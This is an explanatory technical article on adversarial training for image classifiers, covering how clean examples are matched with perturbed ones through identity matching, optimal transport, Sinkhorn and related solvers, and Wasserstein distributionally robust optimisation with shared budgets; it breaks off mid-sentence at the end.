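# Matching Examples with Perturbations in Adversarial Training: Optimal Transport and Cheaper Alternatives

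## What is matched with what in adversarial training?

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning models harder to fool. During training, an attack algorithm alters the inputs to cause mistakes, and the model learns to give the right answer on the altered inputs. Most of the research concerns image classifiers. A change in the shading of a cat photograph, too slight for a person to notice, can make a classifier label the photograph as a dog. Researchers call such an altered input an adversarial example.

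Any method of this kind needs a rule for matching altered inputs with original ones. Ordinary adversarial training pairs each image with its own altered copy. Other methods pair an image with every altered image in the batch, pair it with a different image, or compute the pairing, usually with optimal transport, the mathematics of moving goods from where they are to where they are needed at the lowest total cost.

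### The ordinary method

The standard formulation comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Let x be an input, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters and L(θ, x, y) the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The developer looks for the parameters that solve a min-max problem:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

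The inner part is the attack, which searches the set S of allowed perturbations for the δ that gives the highest loss on this one example. The outer part is the training, which adjusts θ to make that highest loss small. In most work, S contains every change no larger than a fixed perturbation budget, ε. A common choice for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, is ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. This lets the attacker change every colour value in the image by up to 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The ℓ2 norm instead limits the straight-line length of the whole change.

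Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large neural network, because the loss has many separate peaks. The usual approximation is the projected gradient descent (PGD) attack, which despite its name climbs the loss:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign ∇L(θ, xᵗ, y) )

The attack starts at or near the clean image and computes the direction in which the loss rises fastest. It takes a step of size α in that direction, uses the projection Π to return to the allowed region if the step has left it, and repeats. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five test images from each dataset. It found peaks in the loss that were far apart but almost equal in height, which the researchers took as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not find much worse perturbations. On CIFAR-10, their best model still classified 46% of test images correctly under their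 strongest attacks.

That 46% is a robust accuracy, the share of test examples that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. The attack matters as much as the budget, since a weak attack makes any model look robust. The best-known source of misleading results is gradient masking, in which the model's gradients are useless to attackers, so it resists PGD but is no harder to fool by other means. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on this effect. They broke six of those completely and one partly. They also listed warning signs, such as a one-step attack beating a many-step attack, or random guessing finding adversarial examples where gradients find none. Adversarial training with PGD was one of the two defences that did not rely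 on masked gradients.

Plain PGD can also fail because a fixed step size may suit one model and not another, or because the gradient of the usual loss rounds to zero when a classifier is extremely confident. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed the vanishing gradient problem on a published CIFAR-10 defence. Dividing the model's raw outputs by a constant made PGD far more effective, even though it changed none of the model's decisions. Their remedy was AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adapt their own step size, one with the usual loss and one with a loss that is unaffected by rescaling the outputs. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack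 on more than 50 published models and found lower robust accuracy than originally reported in nearly every case, by more than ten percentage points for 13 models.

Researchers still usually measure robustness with AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analyses the models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that scores defences with AutoAttack. The most robust of the 98 models on the main CIFAR-10 track classifies 93.6% of clean images correctly and 75.28% under attack at ε = 8/255. Across that track, clean accuracy is on average 7.6 percentage points lower than that of the same or a similar architecture with normal training.

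### The matching that is already there

As Mądry and colleagues describe it, once the attack has run, the developer replaces each input with its own perturbed version and trains as normal. For example, perturbed image 5 keeps the label of clean image 5 and has to stay within ε of that image. This identity matching fixes both the point from which the perturbation budget is measured and the label that the perturbed image carries.

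To compare identity matching with alternatives, we can write each matching as a table with a row for each clean point and a column for each perturbed point. The entry Pᵢⱼ is the weight that clean point i shares with perturbed point j. If each side has n equally weighted points, every point has weight 1/n, so each row and each column must add up to 1/n. A table of non-negative numbers that meets these conditions is called a coupling, or matching plan.

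In this notation, identity matching has 1/n in each diagonal cell and zeros elsewhere. Uniform matching, which pairs every clean example equally with every perturbed example in the batch, has 1/n² in every cell. Random matching draws a partner for each example by chance. If no two examples may share a partner, its table also has a single nonzero entry of 1/n in each row and column, but at random positions.

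Next comes a price. The ground cost Cᵢⱼ is the price of matching clean point i with perturbed point j, for instance the squared distance between them. A coupling's total cost is the sum of Cᵢⱼ · Pᵢⱼ over all cells, and optimal transport is the problem of finding the coupling that makes this sum as small as possible:

minimise Σᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ, with every Pᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and with fixed row sums and column sums

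Both the cost and the conditions are linear in P, so this is a linear programme, a well-understood kind of optimisation problem. The textbook *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018) illustrates it with warehouses that hold a raw material and factories that need it. The row sums are the stocks, the column sums are the orders, and P is the shipping plan. One warehouse may supply several factories. Leonid Kantorovich introduced this kind of splitting in 1942. With equal numbers of equally weighted points, though, splitting does not lower the minimum cost, because some optimal plan always matches the points one to one. This is because the corners of the set of couplings are exactly the one-to-one matchings, and a linear cost reaches its minimum at a corner.

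The researcher chooses the ground cost, which determines what "near" means. When the ground cost is the squared distance, the square root of the lowest total cost is a Wasserstein distance between the two sets of points. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (Peyré, 2025) describes optimal transport as comparing two collections "by asking how mass should move".

### Three points on a line

A small example shows how much the matching can matter. Suppose an attack moves three clean points at 0, 1 and 4 to 0.9, 0.2 and 4.5 respectively. The squared distances are as follows.

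| Clean point | to 0.9 | to 0.2 | to 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81 | 0.04 | 20.25 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 12.25 |
| 4 | 9.61 | 14.44 | 0.25 |

Identity matching uses the diagonal, so its mean cost is (0.81 + 0.64 + 0.25) / 3, or about 0.57. The perturbation nearly swaps the first two points, so the optimal coupling matches 0 with 0.2 and 1 with 0.9, which lowers the mean cost to (0.04 + 0.01 + 0.25) / 3 = 0.10. Uniform matching averages all nine cells, which gives 6.48. One-to-one random matching has the same mean cost on average, but a single draw can range from 0.10 to 11.57.

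The uniform matching cost depends little on the attack. If the attacker had left all three points unchanged, it would still be 5.78, because it mostly measures the distances between the clean points. The identity and transport costs would both be zero.

The transport cost never exceeds the identity cost, because the identity plan is one of the couplings in the minimisation. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues, 2026) calls the difference between the two costs, for squared distance, the Monge gap. In the example it is about 0.47. The gap measures wasted movement, since the attacker could have produced the same cloud of perturbed points with shorter moves.

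On a line, simple gradient attacks leave no such gap if all points climb the same loss in small enough steps, with a penalty on squared distance from the start. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues proved that the points then never change order. Two points would have to meet before trading places, and where they meet, the slope of the loss is the same for both, while the penalty pulls each back towards its own side. The swap in the example therefore needs two different losses, as when 0 and 1 have different labels and the attack pushes each towards the other's class.

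In two dimensions, points can move around each other, so they can end up matched with destinations that don't minimize the mean squared distance, even when they all climb the same loss. In one case the same researchers computed, points starting at (−1, 1) and (1, −1) climb to different peaks, at about (2.17, 1.98) and (−3.96, −2.00) respectively. Swapping the destinations would lower the mean squared distance from about 18.3 to 14.0.

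The gap often disappears when budgets are small. If all clean points lie more than 2ε apart and no perturbation is longer than ε, every perturbed point is nearer to its own original than to any other clean point, so identity matching is optimal. Images tend to be far apart when compared pixel by pixel, so the gap should be small for them. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured a gap of about 0.0008 for ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10. For comparison, a perturbation that uses the full ℓ2 budget of 0.5 in their tests has a squared length of 0.25. Transport can differ more from identity matching when budgets are large, or when distances are computed from a model's internal features, which may put different images close together.

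Transport cost can miss the harm an attack does. Suppose the attack had moved the three points to 1, 0 and 4, exactly swapping the first two. The identity cost would be 0.67, but the transport cost would be zero because the collection of points is unchanged. If 0 was a cat and 1 was a dog, a classifier that was right about both is now wrong about both. One way to fix this is to include the labels in the cost. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (Kim and Kwon, 2026) assigns an infinite cost to matching points with different labels. If 0 and 1 are in different classes, this rules out the lower-cost coupling in the earlier example, and the cost goes back up to 0.57. Swaps within a class still have zero transport cost.

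### One tool, several jobs

Papers on adversarial training use optimal transport for different purposes, and their titles give little hint of which. To tell them apart, it helps to ask what is matched with what and who is trying to raise or lower the transport cost.

Wasserstein distributionally robust optimisation (WDRO) matches the observed dataset with a shifted version of it, and the transport cost limits how far the attacker may shift the dataset as a whole. The examples therefore share one budget instead of each having its own. If the mean squared distance may not exceed 0.25, an attacker with three points can move each of them by 0.5, or move one by 0.87 and leave the other two alone. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) applied WDRO to neural networks, replacing the hard limit with a penalty on distance.

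Kim and Kwon fit the usual per-example budget into the same framework by using a transport cost that is zero for any move up to ε and infinite beyond, so one example cannot move further because another moves less. With this cost, and for an idealised learner that can choose any classifier, the min-max problem over whole distributions has the same value as the one over separate examples.

A different kind of table has clean examples on both sides, with one class along the rows and another along the columns. It is used to find out how well any classifier could do against an attacker. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019) starts from the fact that if an attacker can make an example of one class indistinguishable from an example of the other, a classifier can get at most one of the two right. With ε = 0.5, the attacker can move both a cat at 0 and a dog at 1 to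 0.5, where any fixed answer is wrong for one of them. Matching many such pairs gives a lower bound on the error rate. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) uses matchings of this sort to obtain bounds for several real datasets. Computing them doesn't require training a model.

Transport can also serve as a distance between a clean batch and its perturbed copy, usually computed on the model's features. *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training* (Zhang and Wang, 2019) perturbs a batch to increase this distance, without using the labels. *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (Bouniot, Audigier and Loesch, 2021) leaves the attack unchanged and adds a transport-based distance to the training loss, so that the model learns to keep clean and attacked features close together. The swap problem applies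 to both methods, because a small distance between two batches does not guarantee that each image's features have stayed near where they were.

Finally, a coupling can choose which examples to combine. The training technique mixup, in Zhang and Wang's summary, makes new examples by linear interpolation between pairs of natural ones. The easiest way to choose the pairs is at random, but optimal transport between two batches favours pairs that are already close. In that case the transport cost is used only to choose the pairs, and the method may never use its value again.

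### Moving pixels is something else

Some papers on "Wasserstein attacks" match pixels within an image rather than examples. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (Wong, Schmidt and Kolter, 2019) lets the attacker move brightness between the pixels of a single image. The rows and columns of the table are pixels, and the ground cost is the distance between them. Sliding a picture one pixel to the right is a small change by this measure, though it may alter many pixel values completely. Greying the whole picture slightly can be a large change, because brightness has to move across the image. With a budget of 0.1, equivalent to moving 10% of the brightness by one pixel, the attack cut a standard CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 94.7% to 3%. Adversarial training against the attack raised accuracy under attack to 76%. The attack was probably weaker than its stated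 budget, since *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (2020) found that its approximate projection produced images much closer to the original than the limit allowed. The Wasserstein distance suits common alterations such as shifts because, according to *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* (2020), it grows roughly in proportion to their size, while the ℓ2 distance does not. Wong and colleagues note that Sinha and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance to perturb the data distribution, whereas they use it to perturb each example. Their training still uses identity matching between examples.

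## How is an optimal matching computed, and what do cheaper methods give up?

Three points have only six one-to-one matchings, few enough to check by hand, but 60 points have about 8 × 10⁸¹. Exact algorithms avoid checking every matching by assigning each point a number called a dual variable.

### Finding the best matching exactly

Suppose clean points A and B are both nearest to perturbed point 1. Matching A costs 1 with point 1 and 2 with point 2, while matching B costs 1 with point 1 and 5 with point 2. If we add 2 to the cost of any match with point 1, A's lowest-cost match becomes point 2, at 2 versus 3, while B's is still point 1, at 3 versus 5. Giving each clean point its lowest-cost match now produces a one-to-one matching, and no other matching can have a lower total. This matching is also optimal under the original costs, because every one-to-one matching uses point 1 exactly once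 and so had its total raised by the same 2. Its original total is 3, compared with 6 for the other matching.

The Hungarian algorithm, which Harold Kuhn described in 1955, adjusts prices until a matching without clashes exists. Its running time grows as n³, where n is the number of points on each side. It requires the same number of equally weighted points on both sides, which is normal in adversarial training because each clean image has one perturbed copy. *Computational Optimal Transport* also describes the auction algorithm, which matches an unmatched point to its cheapest option and raises that option's price by the gap to the point's second-best option, plus a small increment. Any point previously matched to that option becomes unmatched and must be matched again. The total cost of the final matching is at most n increments above the optimum.

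Problems with unequal weights need a more general solver, usually the network simplex algorithm. It starts from any valid coupling, computes the corresponding dual variables, and looks for a pair whose cost is lower than those variables imply. It then adds weight to that pair's cell and alternately subtracts and adds the same amount around a loop of other cells, so that the row and column sums stay the same. When no such pair remains, the coupling is optimal. Most of its cells are zero. With 60 points on each side, at most 119 of the 3,600 cells are nonzero. According to *An econometrician's guide to optimal transport* (2026), network simplex and shortest-path methods are often preferable to extensions of the Hungarian algorithm for such problems, and the widely used Python library POT includes a network simplex solver.

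### How many points are too many?

Matching a batch of 60 images requires a table of 3,600 costs. Matching all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images requires 2.5 billion, which take up 10 gigabytes as 32-bit numbers. The running time grows faster than the table, with the cube of the number of images, and 60³ is 216,000 while 50,000³ is 125 trillion.

It is fair to call exact matching intractable for whole datasets, as papers often do, but the main obstacle is the number of points. The number of dimensions only affects the time it takes to fill in the cost table. *Designing Optimal Transport Flows* (Malnick, Rusanovsky and colleagues, 2026), for example, calls exact matching intractable for high-dimensional data. The paper is about flow matching, a way of training image generators on matched pairs of noise and images. To check one of their results, the researchers ran the Hungarian algorithm on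 10,000 pairs of images, which requires a 400-megabyte cost table.

Exact matching is practical for ordinary training batches. Splitting 50,000 images into batches of 60 and solving each batch exactly takes about 180 million basic steps, roughly 700,000 times fewer than matching the whole dataset at once. By comparison, a typical CIFAR-10 network needs hundreds of millions of multiplications to process a single image once, and a ten-step PGD attack runs the network forwards and backwards ten times for every image. Exact solvers make poor use of graphics processors, so the difference in running time is smaller than the difference in these counts, but a small exact matching still takes little time compared with the attack. Some methods solve small problems exactly, such as k-mixup, which matches small groups of training examples before mixing them.

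### Sinkhorn: a faster but blurred answer

The Sinkhorn algorithm solves a slightly different problem, which rewards couplings for spreading out their weight:

minimise Σᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ − η H(P), where H(P) = −Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ (log Pᵢⱼ − 1)

H is the entropy of the coupling, and it rises as the weight spreads more evenly over the cells. The strength of the entropic regularisation, η, determines how much extra transport cost the spreading is worth. The solution always has the form Pᵢⱼ = uᵢ Kᵢⱼ vⱼ, where Kᵢⱼ = exp(−Cᵢⱼ/η) is large for cheap pairs and close to zero for expensive ones. That leaves one unknown multiplier for each row and one for each column, or 120 numbers for a batch of 60. The algorithm finds them by taking turns:

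1. Compute K from the costs and set every column multiplier to 1.
2. Choose the row multipliers that make each row add up to its required weight.
3. Choose the column multipliers that do the same for each column, which usually upsets the rows a little.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until rows and columns are both right to within a chosen tolerance.

Take two clean and two perturbed points, with a cost of 0 on the diagonal and 1 off it. K then has 1 on the diagonal and exp(−1/η) off it. Each row of K adds up to 1 + exp(−1/η) but should add up to 1/2, so step 2 divides every entry by 2(1 + exp(−1/η)). The columns are now right as well, because the table is symmetric, and the algorithm stops after a single pass. Each diagonal entry is

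1 / (2(1 + exp(−1/η)))

This approaches 0.5, the exact matching, as η shrinks towards zero, and 0.25, the uniform matching, as η grows.

| η | Diagonal entry | Off-diagonal entry | Transport cost | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.49998 | 0.00002 | 0.00005 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.440 | 0.060 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.366 | 0.134 | 0.27 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.262 | 0.238 | 0.48 | 0.998 |

The last column uses a scale from *On Fitting Flow Models with Large Sinkhorn Couplings* (Klein, Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues, 2025). The scale divides the coupling's entropy, defined here as −Σ P log P, by log n and subtracts 1. For any number of points, this gives 0 for a one-to-one matching and 1 for the uniform coupling.

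These costs could come from two clean points that are one unit apart and that the attack left unchanged. The exact transport cost is zero, but with η = 1 the blurred coupling has a cost of 0.27. A method that measures the size of an attack by this cost therefore needs a small η or a correction. A common correction subtracts, for each batch, half the cost of matching it with itself.

Blurring also changes which points are matched. In the three-point example, the exact coupling matches the clean point at 0 only with 0.2. With η = 1, the clean point at 0 puts about two thirds of its weight on 0.2 and one third on 0.9, its own perturbed copy. The mean cost rises from 0.10 to about 0.25.

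The effect of η depends on the size of the costs. If every cost is ten times larger, the same η gives a much sharper coupling, so η values from two papers are comparable only if their costs are on the same scale. To account for this, Klein and colleagues multiply η by the standard deviation of the costs.

A very small η causes two problems. First, with a cost of 20 and η = 0.1, K contains exp(−200), which rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. Working with logarithms avoids this but requires many extra operations. Second, the number of passes needed rises steeply as η falls, and logarithms don't help with that. Klein and colleagues allowed up to 50,000 passes in their experiments.

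In return, each pass takes only about n² operations, and these are matrix multiplications, which suit graphics processors. The transport cost also changes smoothly as the points move. This helps attacks that follow the cost's gradient, because with an exact solver the gradient can jump whenever two points exchange partners. Sinkhorn robust optimisation uses the same entropy penalty to help define how far an attacker may shift a dataset.

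### Removing the blur

*A Fast Proximal Point Method for Computing Exact Wasserstein Distance* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2018) introduces an inexact proximal point method for optimal transport (IPOT), designed to keep Sinkhorn's speed without blurring the coupling. IPOT penalises the difference between each new coupling and the previous one, instead of penalising concentrated weight. As the coupling converges, the penalty fades and stops distorting the result.

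In practice, each pass multiplies K by the current coupling, entry by entry, and then rescales the rows and columns once. In the two-by-two case with a penalty strength of 1, each pass multiplies the ratio of the off-diagonal to the diagonal entries by exp(−1), or about 0.37. The diagonal entry is 0.366 after one pass, 0.440 after two, 0.497 after five and 0.49998 after ten. After t passes, the result is the same as Sinkhorn's with η = 1/t, but without building K from a tiny η.

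The "exact" in the paper's title describes the result the method approaches if it runs long enough, and stopping after a few passes still leaves some blur. The convergence proof also assumes that the errors from incomplete rescaling shrink quickly enough. Xie and colleagues concede that this is hard to check, and they use a single rescaling per pass because it worked in their experiments. The computing time was close to Sinkhorn's, but the method as they wrote it keeps the whole coupling in memory.

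### Sorting on random lines

When all points lie on a line and the ground cost is squared distance, sorting the clean and perturbed values separately and pairing them in order gives an optimal matching. Sliced transport projects the points onto many random lines, sorts them on each line, and averages the resulting costs. Sorting 50,000 numbers takes roughly 800,000 comparisons, while the full cost table has 2.5 billion entries.

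Each line produces its own matching, so this method gives a distance between the two collections but no single coupling that pairs their members.

The matchings on individual lines can also be poor. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and projecting onto a random line typically shrinks a perturbation by a factor of about 55. The distance between two images typically shrinks by the same factor, but with 50,000 images on one line, neighbouring images are much closer together than a typical pair. Even a tiny perturbation can therefore change the sorted order and put the perturbed copy of one image next to an unrelated image. Sliced transport can still detect a shift in a whole collection, but it is a poor way to choose a partner for each image.

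### Matching inside a batch

Minibatch transport solves a separate matching problem for each training batch. The usual objection is that the result is biased, because a point's best partner in the whole dataset is probably not in its batch. How much this bias matters depends on where the two sets being matched come from.

If two batches are drawn independently from a dataset that is half zeros and half ones, the true transport cost is zero because both come from the same distribution. But the squared distance between matched points averages 0.5 with one point per batch, 0.375 with two, and about 0.07 with 60. Averaging over more batches of the same size doesn't reduce this bias. Klein and colleagues likewise say that extra training steps can't make up for small batches. In high dimensions, the bias shrinks much more slowly as the batches grow.

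Adversarial training usually matches a batch with its own perturbed copy, which is a far easier case because every image's original is always there. Placing the batch solutions side by side gives a valid coupling of the whole dataset, so their average cost cannot be lower than the full transport cost. It cannot be higher than the identity cost either, because identity matching is available within each batch:

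full transport cost ≤ average minibatch cost ≤ identity cost

The bias is therefore at most the Monge gap, the difference between the two outer costs. If identity matching is optimal, there is no bias. The objection is stronger when a method matches two different batches, as mixup does.

### Remembering the matching, or computing it in advance

A solver can also reuse its work from one batch to the next. *ODE-free Neural Flow Matching for One-Step Generative Modeling* (Shou, 2026) describes LOOM, which keeps one list of partners for the entire dataset. The list starts with arbitrary pairs. For each training batch, LOOM finds the best matching between the batch's examples and their current partners, then updates the list. The total transport cost never rises, and for 50,000 examples the list needs about 200 kilobytes instead of 10 gigabytes. Progress can stall, though, if further improvement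 requires more points to exchange partners at once than one batch can hold.

Semi-discrete transport handles the case where one side is a finite dataset and the other is a continuous distribution, such as random noise. Before training, an algorithm fits a numerical offset to each data point. Each new noise sample then goes to the data point with the lowest sum of distance and offset, which takes one scan of the dataset to find. Chen and Levine note in *Scaling Online Optimal Transport Minibatches for Flow Matching* (2026) that the offsets need a separate fitting stage, which may fail to converge on large image datasets without class labels.

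Both methods work better when the points don't move. In adversarial training, the perturbed points move each time the model changes, so stored partners and prices go out of date. The methods would be more useful for matching clean examples with each other or with a fixed set of targets.

### When identity matching is already optimal

No solver is needed when perturbations are so small that identity matching is already optimal. To see why, let g be the smallest distance between any two clean points, and suppose that the attack moves no point further than g/2. Take any perturbed point x′ⱼ and a clean point xᵢ other than its original. The triangle inequality gives

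‖xᵢ − x′ⱼ‖ ≥ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ − ‖xⱼ − x′ⱼ‖ ≥ g − g/2 = g/2 ≥ ‖xⱼ − x′ⱼ‖

No other cell in a column therefore has a lower cost than the diagonal one. Every coupling must put a weight of 1/n into each column, so none can have a lower total cost than identity matching. In the example with points at 0, 1 and 4, the smallest gap is 1, but the attack moved two of the points by 0.9 and 0.8, which made a better coupling than the identity possible.

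Asadulaev, Shutov and colleagues (2023), in *A Minimalist Approach for Domain Adaptation with Optimal Transport*, proved this half-gap condition in different terms. They showed that small attacks are cyclically monotone maps, which means that reassigning destinations among any group of points cannot lower the total squared distance. Optimal matchings have exactly this property. The proof doesn't use the classifier, its loss or its gradient, so the result also holds for random noise of the same size, although the researchers present it as a connection between adversarial attacks and optimal transport.

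Their aim was domain adaptation, in which a classifier trained on one kind of image has to work on another. They reversed the usual attack so that it made the classifier predict correctly, then used optimal transport to extend the change to unlabelled images. An earlier version, *Connecting adversarial attacks and optimal transport for domain adaptation* (2022), reported that a perturbation size of 0.45 met the condition on all its datasets.

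The condition must use the same distance as the ground cost. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets an image move a Euclidean distance of up to 1.74, because all 3,072 colour values can change at once. The guarantee therefore requires the two closest images in the dataset to be at least 3.48 apart. A single pair of near-duplicates breaks it, even if exchanging partners could lower the cost only for those two images.

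Identity matching often remains optimal under much larger changes. Malnick and colleagues replaced images with low-resolution versions and then mixed in random noise. When the mix was 50% noise, the Hungarian algorithm still matched 99.9% of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images with their own altered copies. For a dataset of faces, compared in the compressed representation of an image generator, it matched 100%. Beyond 50% noise, it matched fewer images with their own copies. Attacks are a harder test, because they may deliberately move an image towards another class, while random noise rarely moves one image towards another. Still, the result fits the tiny Monge gap that Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured for ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10.

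For small perturbations and pixel distances, an exact solver will mostly return the diagonal, which matches each example with its own perturbation, and a Sinkhorn solver will return a blurred version of it. A developer can check this before running either solver. If the smallest cost in every column is on the diagonal, identity matching is optimal. The test is more likely to fail for feature distances, since a small change in the pixels can change the features a lot.

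### What larger and better couplings do in flow matching

The most detailed recent measurements of couplings come from flow matching, not adversarial training. The models generate images or predict how cells change, and the researchers did not test their robustness to attack. But the experiments show how large a coupling is now practical to compute, and whether a lower transport cost helps a model learn.

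A flow-matching model learns to turn random noise into images. Each training example joins a noise sample to an image with a straight line, and the model learns which way to move from a random point on that line. If the pairs are random, many lines cross or pass close to each other in different directions. The model learns an average of these directions, so its paths curve and it needs many small steps to follow them accurately. Optimal transport pairs noise with nearby images, which reduces the crossings.

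Shou proved that random pairing is worse still for a model that turns noise into an image in one step. Such a model minimizes a squared loss by producing the average of all the training images, whatever the noise.

Klein and colleagues matched up to 2,097,152 points at once, instead of the usual 256 or so. They split the work among 8 or 16 graphics processors and recomputed the costs in blocks, so they never had to store the full set of costs in memory. The table shows their results for ImageNet pictures shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels. The scores are Fréchet inception distances (FID), which compare the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better.

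| Points matched at once | 4 steps | 16 steps | About 115 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random pairs) | 66.4 | 12.1 | 5.55 |
| 2,048 | 38.2 | 10.0 | 5.89 |
| 65,536 | 33.1 | 9.28 | 4.88 |
| 524,288 | 31.5 | 9.19 | 4.85 |

At four steps, moving from random pairs to groups of 2,048 brings about four fifths of the total improvement, and making the groups 256 times larger brings the rest. At about 115 steps, the benefit is small, and groups of 2,048 do slightly worse than random pairs. Klein and colleagues recommend a blur of around 0.1 on their scale because sharper couplings take longer to compute and help less in high dimensions. They did not retune the learning rate for each group size, so some settings may perform better than the comparison shows.

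Klein and colleagues' couplings do not depend on the model, so they can be computed before training begins. Chen and Levine compute a new coupling at every training step, which is closer to what adversarial training would need. They used a fast Sinkhorn program that avoids storing the full table. Matching about 8,000 points took around 0.08 seconds, and even with 10,240 points the matching took less than 10% of each training step. Peak memory rose from 39.96 to 41.08 gigabytes. These figures come from large image models on powerful graphics processors, where the rest of the step also requires a lot of computation. Even so, matching thousands of points per step is clearly feasible if some blur is acceptable.

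The gains in image quality were modest. On ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, replacing exact matching of 128 points with Sinkhorn matching of 10,240 improved the FID from 16.95 to 16.36 at 25 steps. The effect was clearer for data on blood cells responding to an immune signal. The variance of the gradients, a measure of noise in the training signal, fell from 1.18 with 128 points to 0.38 with 8,192, and the predictions improved.

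Chen and Levine also proved that the excess transport cost of minibatch matching approaches zero as the batch grows, and that for any given batch size, a large enough batch has lower gradient variance. The variance result assumes that the model has already learned its task as well as possible, and the theory for blurred couplings assumes that Sinkhorn has fully converged.

Transport cost is only a proxy for how well a matching helps a model learn. Han, Tae and Lee (2026), in *Gradient-Aware Optimal Transport for Flow Matching*, give an example with noise points at (−1, 0) and (1, 0) and targets at (0, −1) and (0, 1). Every noise point is equally far from every target, so the two possible one-to-one matchings have the same transport cost. The researchers chose a small model whose prediction error is also the same for both. One training step on the first matching lowers the test loss by 0.0235,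 while one step on the second lowers the same loss by 0.0118. The results differ because the errors, though equal in size, change the model's parameters in different directions.

Their method estimates how each pair would affect the loss after the next update and uses these estimates to choose among a set of ready-made couplings. On CIFAR-10 with four steps, the FID was 58.2 for random pairs, 39.8 for minibatch transport and 36.0 for the new method. On ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels with 50 steps, minibatch transport did worse than random pairs (48.8 against 45.2), and the new method reached 42.7.

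Part of the improvement may come from varying the pairs. In a control experiment on CIFAR-10, Han and colleagues picked couplings at random from the same set. With 16 steps, this improved the FID from 14.7 to 12.9, compared with 12.1 for the new method. With four steps, it didn't help. The new method also evaluates couplings over only one update, so a coupling that helps now could be a poor choice over a longer run.

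The two-by-two example should also apply to adversarial training wherever the coupling decides which targets or mixtures a model learns from, because there too the gradient depends on the pairs as well as on their total cost. It matters less for ordinary adversarial training, where each perturbed example already has an original and a label. In flow matching, noise has no natural partner, so the pairs can be rearranged without losing anything.

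## What does an attacker gain when the whole dataset shares one budget?

Ordinary adversarial training gives every example the same perturbation budget, ε, and the attacker wastes much of it. Some images need only a tiny change before the model misclassifies them, while others are classified correctly anywhere within ε. The attacker could cause more errors by using the leftover budget elsewhere. Wasserstein distributionally robust optimisation (WDRO) allows this because it limits the movement of the dataset as a whole.

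### Three points and one budget

Suppose three equally weighted points lie at distances 1, 2 and 4 from their nearest misclassified inputs. With a budget of 1 for each point, the attacker can flip only the first, which is one third of the weight. If 1 is instead the limit on the average distance, the attacker can move the points a total distance of 3. This is enough to flip the first two points, or two thirds of the weight, if the third stays where it is.

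An average budget of 4/3 gives the attacker a fourth unit. WDRO lets the attacker use it to move a quarter of the third point's weight the whole way, whereas moving the whole point a quarter of the way would not get it misclassified. The misclassified share is then 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/12 = 3/4. In the coupling, the third point's row has two nonzero entries, 1/4 at the original location and 1/12 at the misclassified one. This is like an attacker who alters that input one time in four.

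The attacked dataset now has four locations, one more than the clean dataset. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, point out that an attacker with a fixed list of possible destinations never needs more than N + 1 locations for N examples. Dividing the examples' weight among the destinations is a linear programme with one condition on each example's total weight and one on the shared budget, so it has an optimal solution with at most N + 1 nonzero weights. Every example needs at least one of these, so the attacker has to split at most one example.

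The order p of the Wasserstein distance determines how steeply the cost of a move rises with its length. If dᵢ is the distance that example i moves, and no example is split, the limit is

( average over i of dᵢᵖ )^(1/p) ≤ ε

Order 1 limits the average distance, and order 2 limits the root mean square distance. As the order grows, the longest move counts for more. At order infinity only the longest move counts, so every example has its own budget of ε, as in ordinary adversarial training.

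In the three-point example with ε = 1, the attacker has a budget of 3 units at every finite order p. Moving the first point uses 1 unit, and the remaining 2 units are enough to move 2/2ᵖ of the second point's weight.

| Order | What ε limits | Share of weight flipped with ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Average distance | 2/3 |
| 2 | Root mean square distance | 1/2 |
| 4 | Fourth root of the average fourth power | 3/8 |
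| ∞ | Longest distance | 1/3 |

For the same ε, sharing the budget never makes the attacker weaker. If no example moves further than ε, then neither the average nor the root mean square distance exceeds ε, so any attack that keeps every example within ε also satisfies the shared budget. A shared budget also allows attacks that move some examples much further than ε. A drop in accuracy from order infinity to order 2 therefore comes from a larger set of allowed attacks, including some changes that a person might notice.

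### One price for all movement

In WDRO, the attacker searches over every distribution Q within distance ε of the dataset for the one with the highest average loss. That search looks impossibly large, but it has a much simpler dual form, which Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, give for finite orders:

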